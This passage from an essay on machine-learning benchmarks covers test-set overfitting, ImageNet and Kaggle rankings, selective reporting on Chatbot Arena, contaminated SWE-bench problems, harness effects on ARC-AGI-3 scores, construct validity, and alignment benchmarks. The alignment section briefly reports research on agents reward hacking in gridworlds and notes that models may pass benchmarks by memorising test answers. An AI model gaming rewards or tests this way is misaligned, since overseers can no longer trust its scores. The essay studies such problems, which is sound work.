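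The order of the systems hardly changed. The top one fell to third and the fourth rose to first, though they were practically tied at 72.2% each. The stable order is a little less impressive given that the original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, since a test is unlikely to misrank systems that far apart. It is weaker evidence about systems with close scores, which are the ones a claim to a new record usually compares.

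A change in the images could also have masked a small amount of overfitting. Kaggle contests avoid this problem because both parts of the test data come from the same source and competitors adapt to only one of them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The Higgs team seems to have been an exception, but not the only one. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle problems, uses the final leaderboards because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

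Kaggle is a favourable case in some ways. It limits how often people can submit, and competitors know that unseen data will decide the prize, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting. People who published ImageNet results had neither constraint.

Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt ran a more demanding test than Recht and colleagues, who had changed the images but kept the trained systems. Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in its size and number of classes. They chose its images from a noisy collection of web pages, purely by how well the captions matched each class. They then trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking was exactly the same as on ImageNet, and so was each design's relative improvement over earlier ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka count six designs,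 which can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

ImageNot bears directly on whether AlexNet was an exemplar. A researcher who copied AlexNet in 2012 was betting that a design that worked on ImageNet's photographs would work on other pictures. The bet was sound, at least for image classification, because the ranking of models did not depend on ImageNet's particular images.

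Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Recht, Roelofs and Shankar worked on both the ImageNet and the Kaggle study, and Hardt worked on the Kaggle study and ImageNot. Some outside support comes from Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou, who tested systems on MNIST digits that almost nobody had used before and, according to Mania and colleagues, saw no overfitting.

### Why the rankings held

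In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain the rankings by how researchers behave, since the theoretical worst case requires behaviour that is rare in practice. They name two habits that help.

One explanation for why scores survive competition is that researchers care mainly about whether a new system beats the previous best. They publish when it clearly does and otherwise move on. Blum and Hardt had already noticed that people who work this way are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm to themselves. They ignore most of the information in the scores, and what they ignore can't mislead them.

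Researchers also build similar systems, which helps protect rankings. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet systems in pairs and checked how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. This happened 85% of the time, compared with the 62% expected on average if the systems had made their mistakes independently. Similarity protects a ranking because an unlucky choice of test images hurts both systems at once. At those rates, on 10,000 images, the random error in the gap between two systems has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.6. Similarity also means that researchers have tried far fewer substantially different sets of answers than the number of submissions suggests.

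The monoculture that Koch and Peterson criticise also made the benchmark's ranking more reliable, because researchers who copied one successful solution produced systems that fail on the same images. The exemplar and the benchmark may therefore have helped to keep each other in use. This reliance on shared failures also suggests that a benchmark ranks radically new approaches less reliably. Recht and colleagues tested an image classifier from before deep learning, and it kept its rank, but it was so far behind the others that its rank could hardly have changed.

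Neither habit is a guarantee, because both depend on researchers' choices, which may change when a good ranking is worth a lot of money.

### Language models and the Chatbot Arena

Hardt thinks the ImageNet era's stable rankings do not extend to language models. ImageNet's competitors trained on the same images, whereas language models train on huge collections of web pages that differ from company to company. Nobody outside a company knows how much of its training data resembles the test. A weaker model may rank higher because it trained on more material like the test. Many benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks, and Hardt reports that adding weak models to some popular ones can change the order of the leaders.

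His proposed remedy for unequal practice is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. A model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another before the extra training, which made the rankings agree much better on every benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but a buyer who wants to use a model without further training may care more about the original score.

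*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further. It proposes treating test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model, and it favors contests in which independent teams all compete within a fixed period. This proposal is close to DARPA's original arrangement.

The best-documented recent failure concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and became the usual place to compare chatbots. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale like the one for chess ratings. The predicted chance that model A beats model B is

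$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}},$$

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. Because visitors bring new prompts every day, there is no fixed test set to memorise, and one might expect adaptive reuse to be less of a problem.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these votes, covering 243 models, and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score creates the same selection problem as before, except that one competitor supplies most of the entrants.

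Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of about 20 points either way. Four other models ranked between them, although the difference was due to chance. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would look about 20 points better than it was. When the versions really differ, part of the gain is real, because the company also learns which version people prefer. The practice is unfair because the company's rivals did not get the same opportunity.

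The paper also simulates the effect of private testing but reports the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence that the problem exists, but neither it nor the simulation shows how large the problem usually is.

The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Visitors write new prompts each day, but these are evidently similar enough to earlier prompts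 that training on the earlier ones helps.

Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and felt that the site had shown its models too rarely. They disclose this, and much of their analysis uses public data. The Arena had let companies see their unimpressive scores while hiding them from the public. The team recommends that it publish every score and limit each company to a few private versions, perhaps three at a time. This advice complements Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which hides unimpressive scores from competitors because they could exploit them.

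### Benchmarks that wear out in months

Other recent benchmarks have failed because of their contents. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and the benchmark's tests accept or reject it. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one. In February 2026 it published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

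That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct fix, an honest programmer could score no more than about 84%, and a higher score would suggest memorised answers. The tests probably accept some correct fixes, so the ceiling isn't that sharp, but the ranking near the top may well have depended more on memory than on skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In July 2026 it also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark.

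FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, became saturated because models improved. When the institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, the outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43. But errors in a few dozen problems can't explain such a large rise.

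Scores on ImageNet, by contrast, improved steadily for nearly a decade. A student could start a doctorate on it, learn what the field knew, contribute something and finish while the benchmark was still hard. Fourteen months is shorter than most doctorates, so if newcomers need years of work on one problem to pick up a field's tacit knowledge, benchmarks like FrontierMath Tier 4 don't last long enough for them to do so.

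A saturated benchmark is no longer useful as a measure, but people can still learn from a good solution to it. Beginners can learn from MNIST just as students still learn from the inclined plane, long after physicists solved it.

A short contest can also spread a solution. The Higgs contest, which ran for about four months in 2014, helped make XGBoost well known. This program, which combines many decision trees, then became one of the main tools in Kaggle competitions, and anyone could download it and try it on a different problem. Newcomers can learn much less from FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch keeps most of the problems secret to protect the test, and the winning solution is a company's proprietary model, which outsiders can query but cannot take apart and rebuild as they did with AlexNet.

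A task can also outlast its test sets. DARPA's speech researchers worked on one task for many years because the organisers kept supplying fresh test data. Modern benchmark designers could do the same, though it is expensive when the items are research-level mathematics. It is not enough to keep adding items that the current best model gets wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

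## What a benchmark score measures

Researchers can trust a benchmark's ranking and still not know what the best systems are good at. Systems that do better on ImageNet mostly do better on other sets of photographs. But people who cite the scores often want to claim more, for example that computers can now recognise objects, or that a language model can reason. Whether the scores support such claims is a question of construct validity, which psychologists worked out in the 1950s for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

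### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like an intelligence test. The systems are the test takers, and the photographs or questions are the test items. If $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models $F$, and $I$ for the conclusion that someone wants to draw, the argument has the form

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $A$ is a list of assumptions. Suppose a post office learns that a program gets 99.87% of MNIST's digits right and concludes that it will sort letters just as accurately. The post office is assuming that people write on envelopes as they did for MNIST, that another program can find the postcode and cut it into single digits, and that accuracy on digits equals accuracy on whole postcodes. The last assumption is plainly false. If mistakes are independent, the program will misread about 0.65% of five-digit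 postcodes, five times its error rate on digits. The MNIST score is still correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

Some philosophers hold that validity belongs to the test, which is valid if the trait it is meant to measure causes the scores. Others, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so the same score can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible but use Kane's. They ask researchers to state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Researchers may have to repeat these steps several times.

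To make the work reusable, they break large conclusions into standard steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The system would score about the same on new items from the same population. | The test items are independent of the system, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough. |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks. | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about scores on others. |
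| Conceptualization | It would do about as well at the task in general. | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success at it. |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a particular way. | The rule for acting reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful effects on the wider system. |

After the Fragile Families competition, some sociologists concluded that nobody could do much better than the best score so far. This kind of conclusion requires a further step between conceptualization and decision.

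Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, since one broken span stops traffic. The Netflix Prize failed at the last step because the winning system was more accurate but not worth running.

The main condition of the extrapolation step, that performance is stable across related problems, is very nearly the conclusion the step is meant to support. Researchers can check a few other benchmarks, but they have to assume that the ones they didn't check are similar. The framework is therefore more useful for finding where an argument might fail than for proving that it succeeds.

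### ImageNet, step by step

Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Many people took this drop as a measure of progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka use their steps to work out how far that interpretation was justified.

The scores generalize fairly well. The test set had roughly 100 images per class, enough for a stable estimate, and adaptive reuse of the test set did less harm than theorists had feared. But the dataset's makers discarded photographs whose labels their workers disagreed about, so the scores apply to photographs that people find easy to label, which are probably easier for machines too.

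A system's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict its score on other images, because small changes in how people choose the images, or slight corruptions of them, can lower the score by many points. Rankings transfer much better. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks in 2019 and found that their order stayed almost the same.

A system's ImageNet score depends partly on how the contest defines image classification. The organisers picked most of the 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000, then made the contest harder by including 90 breeds of dog. Being good at telling terriers apart therefore helps a system more on ImageNet than it would on most people's photographs.

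ImageNet also records only one label per image, although Shankar and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 20% of its images have several plausible ones. A photograph of a dog beside a mailbox might carry either label. Even a system that recognised everything in every photograph would match the official label on only 90% of the whole set if each ambiguous image had exactly two plausible labels and the system picked one at random.

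The contest dealt with this through its top-5 metric. A system gives five guesses for each image and is marked correct if the official label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer" to show how badly this metric can fail. A system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit, despite four absurd guesses. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, although all five would be sensible for a picture of a dog sitting in a street. They would prefer a metric that allows several correct labels per image, as some other benchmarks do.

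Error rates depend heavily on the metric, so no single figure is AlexNet's error rate at recognising objects. Its winning error rate of 16.4% is a top-5 figure, which means the network had five guesses per image. When Recht and colleagues later ran a version of the network on ImageNet's original images and allowed it only one guess, it was wrong 43.5% of the time.

Rankings are more robust than scores because a defect that changes every system's score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Missing labels, too many dogs and a lenient metric would upset the order only if they affected some systems much more than others. For the most part they evidently didn't, since the systems rank in largely the same order whether the metric allows one guess, five guesses or several correct labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that systems that did better on ImageNet tend to be better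 at classifying images, and they agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that this is enough to track engineering progress.

A ranking does not show how much better the later systems are. When Beyer and colleagues had experts relabel ImageNet images in 2020 and allowed several labels for each, the gains from one system to the next shrank. Some of the apparent progress was probably in guessing which of several acceptable labels ImageNet's makers had recorded. The scores therefore do not show that the systems of 2015 made an eighth as many mistakes as those of 2010 at image classification in general, or that they could recognise 96% of what people photograph.

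### Benchmarks of everything

ImageNet at least has a fairly definite task. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks of "general" ability cannot measure what people claim they measure. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

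The main examples in Raji and colleagues' critique are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". GLUE's makers offered it as a test of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that anyone who wanted to test such an ability would choose tasks systematically, or from a theory of what the ability consists of. Designers instead mostly used what was easy to get, and the resulting collections may have little to do with any problem outside machine learning. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, who observed that many in her field had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

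Raji and colleagues also think that researchers have turned the common task framework against its original purpose. DARPA's tasks were narrow and practical, so a sponsor could compare the benchmark with the job it stood for. Someone who wants a machine to transcribe telephone calls can check whether the test recordings sound like telephone calls, but nobody can make the same check for language understanding in general. Raji and colleagues say that such vague goals encourage the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce complained about and that DARPA introduced the framework to prevent.

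The museum comparison is weaker than it seems, because every test is finite. A driving test covers a few miles of road, yet it is reasonable evidence that someone can drive on other roads. Examiners know roughly what situations drivers meet and can choose a route that includes a fair sample of them. Nobody has a comparable list for "language understanding", so nobody can say whether nine tasks are a fair sample of it. Still, the rankings of models on ImageNet also held on quite different pictures, so a benchmark's results can generalize further than its contents suggest.

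Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful about testing broad abilities, but they set strict conditions. Researchers would need a theory of how the ability relates to other abilities and what behaviour it should produce. They would also need test items that cover this behaviour, and evidence that the scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones. Psychologists have tried to do this for human intelligence for decades and still find it hard. For language models, it is unclear whether the theories should even resemble those for people. Both papers therefore give grounds to reject many of the same claims about present benchmarks, but only Raji and colleagues rule out general benchmarks in principle.

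### What the makers of 445 benchmarks reported

The best evidence of how common these problems are in language model benchmarks is *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024 at three of them and from 2020 to 2024 at the other three. A keyword search of titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini then removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

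The reviewers used a codebook, a fixed set of questions about each article. The questions covered the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to measure, the task, the metric, and the article's claims based on the results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

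One expert coded each article, and a second expert sorted the answers into standard categories. To see how far the answers depended on the reader, two people independently reviewed a random 46 of the articles. Their average agreement, on a scale called the Brennan–Prediger kappa, was 0.524. The scale corrects for lucky agreement. If two reviewers give the same answer a fraction $p$ of the time on a question with $q$ possible answers, then

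$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}.$$

On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that the reviewers agreed about 76% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. This agreement is moderate, so the review's percentages are useful for showing large patterns but not small differences.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that there are many rival definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles offered a definition that most people in the field would accept. Bean and colleagues mention "harmlessness", which alignment benchmarks often try to measure, as a concept whose definition is contested.

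Benchmark makers often chose test items for convenience. In 12.3% of cases, all the items came from material that was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% some of them did. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on these questions is poor evidence about its reasoning with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

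Only 16.0% of the articles in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most readers could not tell whether a small lead was due to luck. 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. The review's standard for evidence was generous, and a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions was enough to meet it.

These figures are based on what authors reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never defended its validity. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers use most. This omission is unlikely to make the academic benchmarks look worse than they are, because conference reviewers presumably demand more justification than companies do when releasing their own benchmarks.

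Whether a benchmark score is valid evidence depends on the conclusion drawn from it, as Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K shows. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of solving grade-school mathematics problems, although models do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the old ones had leaked into their training data. They are less sure that it measures "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model might fail because it misread the question.

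### One model, two scores

All these arguments rest on the assumption that everyone knows which system earned the score. That assumption was safe for AlexNet but is less safe for a current language model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and a system scores well if it finishes in few actions compared with people.

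On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

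The two published scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The foundation tried all six settings with both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. The gap between the two harnesses therefore has no single value, since it is 36 points at one effort setting and about 80 at another.

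OpenAI had raised the problem about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explained that the official harness deleted the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model had to work out the game again each turn from a partial list of its past moves. When OpenAI's engineers let it keep its reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted a better score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

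In Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula for empirical error, $f$ is whatever turns a test item into an answer, and the score is a property of $f$. For AlexNet, $f$ was essentially a network, but for Astra it is the model, the harness and the reasoning setting together. Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are therefore two different systems, and each score can be a correct measurement of one of them. People go wrong when they attribute either score to "Astra" alone and then compare it with something measured differently.

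TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, immediately compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still far above Sol's score. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with an official score of 30.2%, cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia.

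The right harness depends on the conclusion being drawn. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to cope with such an interface. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the Provider Adapter score. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar point to OpenAI's critics and supporters in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if testers report them, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark.

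For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter is arguably the closer match, because the human players had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment ago. With this adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. "Human parity" on this benchmark therefore means parity with people who completed the level, which is a higher standard than the phrase suggests.

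This does not settle whether Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark, and again in September, that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals while the world is much messier. According to TNW, OpenAI nevertheless presented the model as the start of the AGI era. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the performance impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but doubted that it would carry over to open-ended tasks. All three accept that Astra did well at the games but disagree about the conceptualization step, and more games of the same kind would do little to resolve that disagreement.

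### Agreement on the puzzle without agreement on its meaning

Kuhn's exemplars came with more than a rule for recognising a right answer. When Bernoulli found the speed of water leaving a tank, he used a law that also applied to pendulums and falling bodies. Other physicists could see what his result showed about water because they shared that law as well as the problem. A dataset and a metric don't come with a law that connects a score to other problems. They determine which system scored best, but people have to argue separately about whether that system understands language or merely does well at the nine tasks it was tested on.

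A community can therefore agree completely on a puzzle and how to score it while disagreeing about what success shows, as OpenAI, ARC Prize and Marcus do. Its members may also never say what success is supposed to show, as in a fifth of the articles Bean and colleagues examined, which gave no definition. This weakens the case for treating a benchmark as a paradigm on its own. Researchers may look like Kuhn's puzzle-solvers, with settled rules and steady improvement, but lack the shared theory that made a solved puzzle informative about anything else.

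A defender could argue that normal science tolerates much disagreement about what explains its results, since chemists who shared the laws of combining proportions still quarrelled about atoms. But those chemists agreed that they were weighing substances and disputed why the weights came out as they did. With ARC-AGI-3, people first had to establish whether they were measuring a model or a model with a particular kind of memory.

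DARPA's speech researchers were closer to the chemists' position. They disagreed about the nature of language, but they knew that the score counted wrong words in a transcript, and they knew roughly what a sponsor wanted transcripts for. That purpose limited what anyone could reasonably claim from a low error rate. Benchmarks of general ability have no such purpose, and the people who draw conclusions from them usually did not make them. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore want a benchmark's makers to stay in close contact with its users and to publish the reasons for their design, so that users can tell which assumptions they are accepting.

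## What experiments with alignment tasks have found

Alignment researchers lack anything like the agreed transcripts of DARPA's speech contests, so they have looked for substitutes. Since 2017 they have tried toy worlds whose designers define good behaviour, questions that can lead a model to repeat falsehoods, weak models that stand in for human supervisors, and models with deliberately planted faults. A few of these tasks come close to the common task framework, with shared data, several competitors, a withheld test and a community that builds on the results, but most have only some of those parts.

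### Toy worlds, trick questions and weak teachers

Jan Leike and colleagues published an early set of shared tasks in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each task is a small grid on which a program, called the agent, moves from square to square and learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function, $R$, sets the reward, but researchers score the agent with a performance function, $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and measures both success and safety. In one grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can't get the box out again. It loses points for this under $R^*$ but not under $R$, so maximising reward alone doesn't discourage the move.

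The designers had to decide how much weight to give safety. An agent that does nothing is safe in these grids, but it may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. People could reasonably object to that scoring, but it is the same for everyone who uses the grids. The performance function is hidden only from the agent. Researchers can read it and design their agents to suit it, so it offers less protection than DARPA's withheld recordings.

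Researchers still use the grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists them among the benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, and two recent projects have tested language models on them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes prompts that contain only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, so that a model has to explore instead of copying safe behaviour it remembers. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the grids and adds office versions of the same problems, such as a database migration. These uses suggest that researchers treat the grids more as material for their own experiments than as a competition for the highest score.

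*TruthfulQA* (2021) is closer to an ordinary benchmark. It has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model scores well by not repeating them. The paper found that the large models of the time were much less truthful than people. It also predicted that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem, because models pick up these falsehoods by imitating human writing. Many researchers adopted the benchmark, but the prediction did not hold up well in a later comparison of dozens of models.

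In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model plays the part of a human who has to supervise a more capable AI system. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the task in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They train a large model on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included.
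3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The metric is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where "student" is the large model's accuracy after the second step and "ceiling" is its accuracy after the third. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 0.6. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, an error of one point in the student's score changes the result by 0.5.

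Burns and colleagues tried the procedure on 22 language tasks and found that a simple change to the training helped on most of them. The change rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, which makes it less likely to copy its teacher's mistakes. Other groups then changed the procedure again. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same metric, as do two earlier papers it cites. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

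*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) covers an image version in which AlexNet is the weak supervisor. The student recovered much of the gap when the supervisor was nearly as good as the ceiling model, but less and less as the supervisor got worse. This is discouraging because alignment researchers care most about supervisors that are far weaker than their students.

Of the early tasks, weak-to-strong generalization is the best candidate for an exemplar. It came with a puzzle and a partial solution, and later researchers learned the method by altering it. It has no referee, though, and experimenters can score it only because they know the correct answers. Someone supervising a system that knows more than any human would not have those answers, so a high score is only indirect evidence about that case.

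### How much of a safety score is capability

A company that releases a larger model with a new safety technique may not know whether the size or the technique raised the model's safety score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

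They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the set of weights $w$ (with length 1) that spreads the models out as much as possible. The capability score of model $i$ is the weighted sum

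$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,w_j.$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the models' scores, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, among the strongest models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. For $n$ models without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it is

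$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between two American school mathematics tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. They count anything below 0.4 as low.

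| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' preferences between chatbots | 0.62 | 0.62 |
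| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

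Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models mostly avoided more misconceptions, which counts against its makers' prediction. The correlation was 0.70 even among base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. This shows that progress on the benchmark accompanied general progress, not that any model had become fully truthful.

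The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. One measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends on accuracy. A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the accuracy term is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for the first model and about 0.05 for the second, so the second gets a better (lower) Brier score even though both are equally well calibrated.

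### Why the correlation matters

A safety score that rises with capability can't show progress in alignment by itself, because it would have risen anyway. One way to separate the two is to write a model's safety score as

$$S_i = a + bC_i + u_i,$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from existing models and $u_i$ is whatever capability does not predict. Suppose each extra unit of capability has brought four points on a truthfulness benchmark. A company announces a model that is two units more capable and scores nine points higher. Eight of those points are what anyone would have expected from a model of that capability, and at most one is evidence for the company's new technique.

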